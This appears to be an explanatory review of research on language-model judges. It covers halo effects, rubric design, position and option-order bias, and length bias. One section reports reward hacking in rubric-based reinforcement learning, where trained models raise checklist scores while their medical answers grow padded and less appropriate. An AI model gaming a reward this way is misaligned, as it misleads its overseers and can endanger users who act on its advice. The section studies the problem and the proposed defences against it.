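Some judges score each attribute and give an overall score in the same reply, so the attribute scores appear to explain the overall score. Bhat and Varma tested whether they do in *What makes the whole?* (2026), using four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays.

In the first analysis, the attribute scores predicted the overall scores well, accounting for 76% to 93% of their variation (R² of 0.76 to 0.93). A developer might conclude from this that the judge weighs each attribute and adds up the results, as a careful person would.

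The language model judges and people gave the most weight to different attributes. Bhat and Varma compared the two rankings of importance using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found values from −0.07 to 0.20. If there are no ties, judges and people agreed on which of two attributes mattered more for about 47% to 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

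They also made texts worse on one attribute at a time. Even when a judge's overall score could be rebuilt from its attribute scores, the judge did not necessarily respond to these changes. A low coherence score may therefore be a poor guide to what a writer should fix.

The rubric's structure explained 38% of the variation in how judges combined the attributes, and the choice of model explained 2%. Switching models is therefore unlikely to correct the weights, but reorganizing the rubric may change them a great deal. A developer who knows how much each attribute should count can set the weights in a program and ignore the judge's overall score. Choosing good weights still requires human ratings for comparison.

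### The halo effect

A high R² could also arise in the opposite direction, if a judge forms one impression of the text and lets it influence every attribute score. Researchers who study human raters call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites work on it going back to Edward Thorndike in 1920. Thorndike noticed that supervisors' ratings of people on several traits, such as intelligence and reliability, were more alike than seemed plausible.

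A better sign of a halo than similar scores is correlated errors, where a judge who scores an essay's grammar too high also scores its structure too high. Similar scores alone are not enough, because a skilled writer may be good at both. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured correlated errors by the correlation that remained between trait scores after a statistical model had accounted for other influences. This correlation averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

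That is about the same as the higher of two reference values for trained human raters. Four judges were above that value and eight were below. But the estimate for human raters depended heavily on the statistical model, ranging from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. The human raters also scored a different set of traits from the judges. There is no good evidence that language models show a stronger halo than people do, and the study doesn't settle the question.

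### Together or in separate calls?

The obvious remedy is to judge each criterion in its own call, so that the judge has no earlier score to copy. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines the goal precisely as a verdict on each criterion that stays the same whatever other criteria are in the prompt. Separate calls guarantee this and rule out effects of the order in which criteria appear, although a general impression of the text can still affect the judge's answers.

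In practice, asking each question in a separate call has brought little improvement. Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test of CheckEval, so they put several questions in one prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger test with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge graded about 1,000 texts from nine datasets twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

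This gave 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each dataset. In 16 of them the two designs were equally accurate to within five points, and in seven the result was unclear. The other four were:

| Judge | Texts | Effect of judging all criteria together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | essays by language learners | +5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | essays by language learners | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | long answers to questions | −5.3 points |
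| Gemini 3.8 Flash | chatbot replies | −4.5 points |

Only the two gains on essays remain significant under the study's main correction for 27 comparisons. These gains go against the idea that separate calls improve accuracy by preventing a halo effect, but both judges were poor at this task. Luna gave the same score as the human rating 14% of the time with separate calls and 20% with the whole rubric. Its scores were more than a level too low on average, and showing it all the criteria raised them slightly. With the whole rubric, it did better on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but worse on cohesion.

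*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice for pairwise comparisons. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered the average macro-F1 by only 0.2 points when the judges gave only a verdict. When they also had to write a reason before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse.

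These tests measure how well judges match people, so they cannot show whether separate calls reduce the halo effect. The annotators in the PRIMEAPE study judged all five criteria for a pair before moving to the next, and their verdicts may themselves show a halo effect. They preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10% of pairs, though this is partly because they gave many ties. If people let a general impression influence their verdicts, a judge that does the same may match them better than one that assesses each criterion independently.

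A test with planted flaws would avoid this problem. A developer could add grammar mistakes to an essay without changing its argument, then check whether the judge's score for the argument also drops. Unless such a test shows a clear halo effect, one call with all the criteria is the better default. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and were no more accurate overall.

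## What do narrow questions miss?

A judge can answer a narrow question correctly and still pass a text that fails its reader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family from public housing. When the model Gemma-4-12B explained the denial, it gave the assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. A judge asked whether that reason is true should say yes, but a family that acted on the explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be denied again because of the home.

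### True reasons that do not help

Arunkumar V counts an explanation as useful ("recourse-valid" in the paper) if changing some of the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Let $R_1,\dots,R_m$ be the reasons for a denial, each a minimal set of changeable facts that is enough to cause it. Let Δ be the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites. Then

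$$\text{the explanation is useful} \iff \Delta\cap R_i\neq\emptyset \ \text{ for every } i$$

In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}. The explanation misses the second because it cites only the assets. Citing a single reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason.

To find out how often this matters, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, covering software permissions, food assistance, public housing and student aid, into programs that compute each decision exactly. In six of the seven, when a denial had two or more reasons, acting on just one of them could almost never reverse it. In the seventh, a set of GitHub-style permissions, all the reasons involve the person's role, so acting on any one of them is enough.

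Twenty models then wrote explanations, and three language model judges each rated 2,800 of them from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- Correctness: are the reasons true of this case under the policy?
- Outcome: if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and nothing else, would the request succeed?
- Quality: how good is the explanation overall for the person who was denied?

The last three columns show the AUROC for telling useful explanations from useless ones:

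| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness | Outcome | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

A better judge would not make the correctness question a good test of whether an explanation is useful. When a program checked exactly whether each explanation named a real reason for the denial, its results distinguished useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

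The outcome question is just as narrow as the correctness question, so the problem with the correctness question is its subject rather than its narrowness. Even the broad quality question did much better than the correctness question for all three judges, though partly because of the order of the questions. On 700 explanations, GPT-6 Luna's quality rating had an AUROC of 0.94 when it followed the outcome question in the same prompt, and 0.89 when Luna rated quality in a separate call. Luna's answers to the outcome question were about equally good either way. A developer who wants an overall rating may therefore get a better one by first asking whether the text would achieve its purpose.

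The outcome question is also harder for the judge, which has to apply every rule to a changed case, and Qwen3.8-27B mostly failed at this. Because the question nearly restates the definition of a useful explanation, a high score is evidence that the judge can apply the rules, but not that people would succeed by following the advice. In a test of three small models, Arunkumar V applied the specific changes that their explanations proposed. Among the explanations that counted as useful, the changes reversed the denial only 59% to 64% of the time.

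The right question is harder to find when no program can compute the outcome. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers. In 50 cases, two experts and two language model judges decided which question was less obvious. One expert chose the question from the published paper in 78% of cases, and the other did in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in 52%.

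The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. When the team asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate dependence on a single source from 0 to 3, it gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. The judge could therefore detect the fault, but only after people had noticed it and written a question about it. The experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so their preferences are not a firm standard either.

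### Faults that no single step contains

A proof can also fail although every step looks right by itself. These invented examples show four common ways:

| Fault | Example | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | a proof about all integers covers positive and negative numbers but not zero | Do the cases cover every integer? |
| Lemma used under the wrong assumptions | a proof establishes a lemma for prime numbers and later applies it to 15 | Does 15 meet the lemma's conditions? |
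| Shifting definition | "positive" includes zero in one section but not in another | Does the word mean the same thing in both places? |
| Conclusion that answers another question | the problem asks for all solutions, and the proof shows that one exists | Does the last line answer the problem? |

The questions in the last column are also narrow, but a judge that only checks whether each step is correct will not answer most of them. It can catch the misused lemma if it is given the lemma's conditions, as in the method described earlier that rewrites proofs into blocks. A judge can find the other three faults only by comparing distant parts of the proof or comparing the proof with the problem.

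Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes omitted cases as a confusion between correctness and completeness. If *C* is the set of proposed answers and *P*(*x*) means that *x* solves the problem, the two are

$$\text{correctness: } \forall c\in C,\ P(c) \qquad\qquad \text{completeness: } \forall x,\ P(x)\Rightarrow x\in C$$

The equation *x*² = 2*x* has two solutions, 0 and 2. A proposed answer of 2 passes a substitution check, since 4 = 4, even though it omits 0. Yin's own system made the same kind of mistake, answering *a* = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and a substitution check passed it. Checking that answer more carefully would not have revealed the omission, which was found only when a computer algebra program worked out all the solutions and compared them with the answer.

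Yin also reports an error that arose after the individual steps were checked. The system splits a problem into parts, solves and checks them, and then combines the results. In one case, the final answer was a tampered interval, [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. The step checks could not detect this because they did not cover the combined answer, but a final check did, and the system corrected the error.

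This example shows what kind of fault a final check can find, but it doesn't show that splitting and checking is worth the extra work. On Yin's 20 test problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same model without it solved all 20 every time. Yin attributes the variation in the system's scores mainly to how the model split the problems.

*Stellar Colosseum*, a system for long research proofs, reviews both the parts and the whole. In Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, the process works as follows:

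1. A model divides the planned proof into sections and records which sections depend on which.
2. A local reviewer checks each finished section against its assigned task and the sections it relies on. If the section fails, the system redoes only that section.
3. Global reviewers read the original problem and the assembled proof. They look for all four faults in the table, and also for claims that a local review accepted only conditionally but the proof later treats as settled.
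4. One specific fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it. If the error lies between two sections, the review names both so that the system knows what to repair.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system proved 54% of the 300 theorems in TCS-Bench, which come from theoretical computer science papers. The model alone proved 30%. The system also explores several strategies and revises its drafts, so this gain doesn't show how much the global review contributes.

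Another test gives some evidence that rereading a whole proof is still useful after both kinds of review. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight independent critiques of each finished proof, which separated correct from incorrect proofs with an AUROC of about 0.90. When the team used these critiques to choose between two candidate proofs, the system solved 71% of the problems, compared with 65% when the choice relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict from inside the system. The critiques came from a different model, which may explain part of the improvement.

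### What the judge has to see

Sometimes the question is right but the judge lacks the information to answer it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its search results did not include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the search results, it pointed out that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

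The team tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but showing a cheap judge the documents raised accuracy far more than paying for a stronger one.

A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. The table shows one judge's balanced accuracy on news summaries and on questions with a single correct answer:

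| What the judge saw besides the text | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

Two good summaries of an article can include different facts. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had a reference summary as well as the article, and 31% when it had only the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge mostly compared the two summaries and treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. This problem doesn't arise when only one answer is right.

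The judge may not need the whole source. On answers based on retrieved passages, it found 91% of the marked errors when it was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, and 93% when it was given everything. This shortcut suits errors in what an answer states, but it would probably miss omissions, as a list of the answer's claims can, because both start from what the answer says. The excerpt also has to come from the right document. Using a source that belonged to a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

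Feedback from a judge that doesn't know a text's requirements can make the text worse. Two small open models revised their answers to prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that saw only the answers, the share fell to 70%, while simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. The share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the rest of the request but not the requirements.

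These results suggest that, before splitting an evaluation into separate calls, a person should try to answer each question from exactly what the judge will see. If that is impossible, the judge can only guess.

### Training against a checklist

A poor question does more damage when the judge's scores are used as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. The model may then learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

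Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes. The first is a judge that misapplies the checklist. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recheck the training judge's verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the newly earned passes early in training and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

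Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, the judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the one required.

The second cause is a checklist that leaves out something important, and a better judge cannot fix that. The three stronger models compared a model's medical answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120B. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and relevance by 1.1.

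The checklists' content may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on whether the answer was accurate or avoided unwanted content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation, since they did not train on a more balanced checklist.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead blames the rule that adds up the verdicts. If every criterion earns points separately, a reminder to drink water can make up for failing to send a patient to hospital. In one example, the user writes "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply is almost 11,000 characters long and fails both criteria physicians wrote for this case. One of them requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

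The team checked this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with the same medical criteria but different ways of combining them. The checklist score below resembles what the training rewarded. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training did not use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores.

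| Training reward | Checklist score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the team's method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric also groups the criteria, usually by stage of a medical decision. It rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The scoring therefore applies a reject-if-any rule within each group, then takes a weighted sum across groups.

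Grouping changes which improvements pay. If *w* is a group's weight and *p*<sub>j</sub> is the chance that the answer meets criterion *j*, then improving criterion *i* is worth

$$w\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

per unit of probability, assuming independence. In a group of four where the model meets each of the other three criteria half the time, this is 0.125*w*. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, it is 0.73*w*. Under a plain sum with equal weights, it would always be 0.25*w*. The model therefore gains little from an easy item in a group that it otherwise fails.

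The simplest alternative, one overall score from a judge that read the entire checklist, matched ProRubric on both measures, so in this test a global rating was a better training reward than the sum of narrow verdicts. But every method in the table left the model's answers less appropriate than before training. Training the model to imitate example answers, without a judge, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and the checklist score to about 35, although it lowered accuracy on a hard science test from 41% to 36%.

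The effect of summing also depends on the task. Appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The drop may be largest in medicine because a single decision often matters more than everything else in the answer, and because an answer can satisfy the medical checklists by merely mentioning things.

Other proposed remedies change the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the criteria and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. It also deletes the passage that earned credit and checks whether the judge still gives that credit, which is an easy test to copy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.

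To detect reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's verdicts with those of a stronger judge. This exposes criteria that the training judge marks as met too easily, but it cannot reveal a missing criterion, because both judges use the same list. A developer who trains against a checklist should therefore also have a judge compare answers from before and after training without seeing the checklist, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

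## Do narrow questions remove position bias?

Showing a judge only one answer removes the best-known kind of position bias, in which the judge favours whichever of two answers comes first. This is true whether the judge answers a narrow question or gives a 1-to-10 rating, because neither requires it to compare two answers. The judge can still respond to the order of the score options, the order of the criteria and the place of an error in a long text.

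### Swapping the answers

Researchers usually measure position bias as Zheng and colleagues did, by showing a judge each pair in both orders and counting the changed verdicts. A judge that picks answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first has chosen the first position both times. The standard remedy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, also uses both orders. The developer accepts a verdict that is the same in both and records a disagreement as a tie.

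When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers, calling the pair a tie loses little information. If one answer is better, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, which is no better than chance. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. The judges' first verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time on pairs where the verdict flipped and 60% to 69% of the time on stable pairs, so a judge can also be wrong in both orders.

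Some verdicts change for reasons other than position. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts when given the same prompt again, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. When one of the two models being compared was clearly stronger, verdicts were about equally unstable in either order, and the same model won overall in all ten runs. A swap test therefore needs a baseline, which a developer can get by repeating some pairs without swapping them. A 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues, also called *Judging the Judges*, measures stability under repetition separately from consistency after a swap.

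### Recent judges still flip

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, even GPT-4 changed its verdict on about a third of the pairs. Three tests from 2026 show how much the result depends on what the judge compares. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of chatbot answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of 200 science articles, with each summary cut to about a tenth of its article's length. A benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) announced in April uses two lightly edited versions of the same story.

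| Judge | Texts compared | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | chatbot answers | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | chatbot answers | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120B | chatbot answers | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B | summaries | 24% to 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | summaries | 27% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | summaries | 33% to 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | versions of one story | 66% |

GPT-5.4 flipped most often in the story benchmark, where the median model flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it chose a winner. Two versions of one story may differ too little for any judge to rank them, so these figures do not show that GPT-5.4 is a worse judge than Claude Opus 4.6. Small models can flip often on ordinary answers too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama3-8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. By contrast, *Judging the Judges*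 found a position effect of at most 0.04 on MT-Bench in its comparison of debiasing methods.

Judges also differ in which position they favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. If a judge favours each position equally often, the effects cancel out in a model's average win rate, but the individual verdicts are still unreliable.

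The position a judge favours can also depend on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Zarei and colleagues found that judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

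Telling a judge about position bias has mixed effects. When Yin and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, consistency rose from 80% to 84% for gpt-oss-120B but fell from 87% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. Having the judge review its own verdict for bias raised Opus's consistency to 92% and lowered gpt-oss-120B's to 78%. Judging both orders is more dependable because it exposes every flip, whatever the cause.

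### Narrowing a comparison can cause more flips

A developer can keep the pairwise comparison and narrow the question, for example by asking which summary is more fluent. Zarei and colleagues compared judgments of overall quality with separate judgments of consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The table shows how often verdicts changed after a swap when the article came first:

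| Judge | Overall quality, no ties allowed | One criterion, no ties allowed | One criterion, with ties and a written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 74% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 40% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 25% | 33% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 40% | 18% |

When the judges had to pick a winner, three of the four were less consistent with the narrower question, and all four were less consistent with it when the article came last. This is probably because two summaries can be equally fluent even when one is better overall, and a judge with no other basis for a choice chooses by position. The prompts also differed in wording, so the narrower question may not explain the whole change.

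Flips became much rarer when the judge could call a tie and first had to analyze the summaries in writing on each criterion. Neither change alone reliably reduced flips. Just offering a tie in the overall comparison raised DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate from 53% to 70% when the article came first, although the judge almost never chose a tie.

Much of the improvement came from judges calling ties. With both changes, they called a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. Informativeness remained the hardest criterion, with a median of 43% of verdicts changing, compared with 4% for fluency. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could measure whether the judges became more consistent but not more accurate.

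### The order of the score options

When a judge rates a single text, the prompt often lists what each score means, in order from 1 to 5. This makes the task similar to a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favour options in certain positions. Such a bias is hard to detect in ordinary ratings, because a judge that often picks the last option may be favouring that position, or the texts may deserve a 5.

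Xu and colleagues separated the two explanations by rotating the options. For a scale with *n* points, they used *n* rotations of the usual order and *n* rotations of the reverse order, so that each score appeared exactly twice in each place. A three-point scale needs six orderings. Suppose one judge is sure that a text deserves a 2, while another hesitates between 2 and 3 and picks whichever comes first:

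| Order of options | Sure judge: score (place) | Hesitant judge: score (place) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 (second) | 2 (second) |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 (first) | 2 (first) |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 (third) | 3 (first) |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 (second) | 3 (first) |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 (first) | 2 (first) |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 (third) | 3 (second) |

The sure judge picks each place twice, or 33% of the time, the same rate as chance. The hesitant judge picks the first place four times, the second twice and the third never. Its average score of 2.5 is a fair summary of its hesitation, but the usual order alone would have given 2.

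Xu and colleagues ran this test with six open-weight judges on four datasets: chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, stories from HANNA, and summaries from SummEval. Each of the 2,816 items received ten ratings on a five-point scale, so a judge without position bias would pick each place about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often the top-rated of four summaries of the same article differed between the usual order and the average over all ten orderings.

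| Judge, on SummEval | Chose the first option | Chose the last option | Top summary changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 28% | 17% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18% | 23% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% | 31% | 33% |

The prompts were the same for every judge, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. Across the three datasets with competing answers, the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, which matters to anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers.

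Position bias may not explain all of these changes. A judge that gives whole-number scores will often rate two of four answers equally, and averaging over ten orderings breaks these ties. This could be why gpt-oss-120B, which has little position bias, changed its top summary almost as often as gpt-oss-20B.

### Fewer options do not remove the bias

Yes/no questions might seem safer because they leave only two places to prefer. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine options, and measured the strength of the bias with Cramér's *V*:

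$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(n-1)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of choices the judge makes, *n* is the number of options, and χ² measures how far the choices are from an even spread over the places. *V* is 0 for an even spread and 1 if the judge always picks the same place. With two options, *V* equals |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the share of choices in the first place.

With two options, Gemma-3-27B had a *V* of 0.17, so it chose its favoured position about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no bias. For gpt-oss-20B, *V* was 0.035, or about 52%. The bias was usually weakest with three or five options. But the two-option scale used two descriptions from a five-point scale, and a middling text may fit neither. Position bias is probably weaker for a yes/no question with a clear answer, such as whether a summary names the right city.

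Averaging over several orders works better than changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias by 8%, and adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by 34%. Instructions can also overcorrect. The Collective Intelligence Project's article *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a debiasing prompt that made a model choose option A only 26.6% of the time in a test where its choices had been more balanced.

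Random orders matched human ratings about as well as the ten orders in the exact rotation. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Compared with repeating the usual order ten times, the rotation clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.08. Part of this gain may come from finer scores, since repeating the same prompt gave nearly the same whole number each time.

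A developer can ask a yes/no question twice, once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". If the answers differ, the judge's answer is unreliable, and a person or a stronger model can decide.

### The order of the criteria

Xu and colleagues also had the judges score several criteria in one prompt and rotated the order of the criteria. The position of a criterion significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. On average, the gap between a criterion's best and worst position was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's scores for how engaging a story was averaged 0.52 points above its overall average for that criterion when the criterion came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

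Judging one criterion per call removes this effect, along with any influence from the content of the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared judging criteria separately with judging them together, on medical answers with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict under both designs on 89% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Randomness explains little of these differences, since the judges repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when rerun on the same prompt.

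These changes do not mean that the separate verdicts are better. Separate calls raised agreement with GPT-4.1's verdicts by 1.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it by 4.4 for Qwen3-8B and 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 is also a judge that can be wrong, but the result fits the comparisons with human ratings described earlier, in which separate calls were no more accurate overall. Separate calls also remove the useful context that related criteria can give a judge.

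Separate calls also don't remove bias from the order of the score options. A developer with ten criteria who wants to try three option orders for each would need 30 calls per answer. Putting all ten criteria in one prompt and shuffling both the criteria and the options over three calls costs much less and partly averages out both order effects.

### Where the error stands in the text

A judge may also notice some parts of a long answer better than others. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) placed errors at different points in long responses. GPT-4o detected errors less accurately in the middle than at the beginning or end, and its accuracy generally fell as responses grew longer. A reward model that scores texts without writing a verdict did best when the error was near the end. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) moved a changed sentence around a document, asked models for similarity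 scores, and also found differences between models.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. For nine models, most of them small, they compared scores by where the error appeared. Six models did worst on errors in the middle third of the document, and two did worst on errors at the beginning. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 on errors in the first third, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 in the last.

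He and colleagues got no overall gain from cutting documents into chunks and checking them one at a time, although this keeps passages from being buried in the middle of a long prompt. Averaged over five model settings, the best chunk prompt had an ordinary F1 of 28.9%, compared with 30.6% for the best whole-document prompt. Many of the planted errors were contradictions between distant passages, which a judge cannot detect from a single chunk.

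Asking about one type of error at a time, with the whole document in view, raised the share of errors found from 28% to 37%, but lowered the share of objections that were right from 37% to 16%. For long texts, it may be better to show the judge the whole document but ask about one passage, as in the chunked proof check described earlier, and then have a second call check each objection.

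## Do narrow questions stop judges from rewarding length and style?

A judge that rates one answer at a time can still see the answer's length and formatting. A narrow question might make the judge less likely to reward them, because it directs the judge to one point of content, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Some ways of adding up narrow verdicts also reward length even when every verdict is correct.

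### Telling padding from substance

A longer answer is often better because it contains more of what the reader needs, so a judge that usually picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased. To show verbosity bias, a researcher has to add length without adding value. Zheng and colleagues did this in their 2023 repetitive-list test by adding paraphrased list items. They also showed the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always called these a tie. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 could therefore recognize an exact copy, but both usually preferred an answer that repeated itself in other words. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, adds length by appending repeated sentences.

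A judge could pass a padding test by always preferring the shorter answer. Researchers can check for this with a truncation control, in which one answer is complete and the other is the same answer with the end cut off:

| What the judge rewards | Original or padded version? | Complete or truncated version? |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | padded | complete |
| Content | original, or a tie | complete |
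| Brevity alone | original | truncated |

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) instead compares judges with people. This method works on ordinary answers, but people may favour length too.

### Correcting for length afterwards

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The chatbot's score is its average probability of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change this score. The baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

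Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\text{logistic}\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s}+\psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline, Δ*L* is the difference in length, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction *x*. The tanh function levels off, so extreme differences in length have little extra effect. The corrected win rate leaves out the middle term and averages over all instructions.

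Suppose φ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76. If the regression gives this answer a 60% chance of winning, removing the term lowers the chance to 41%.

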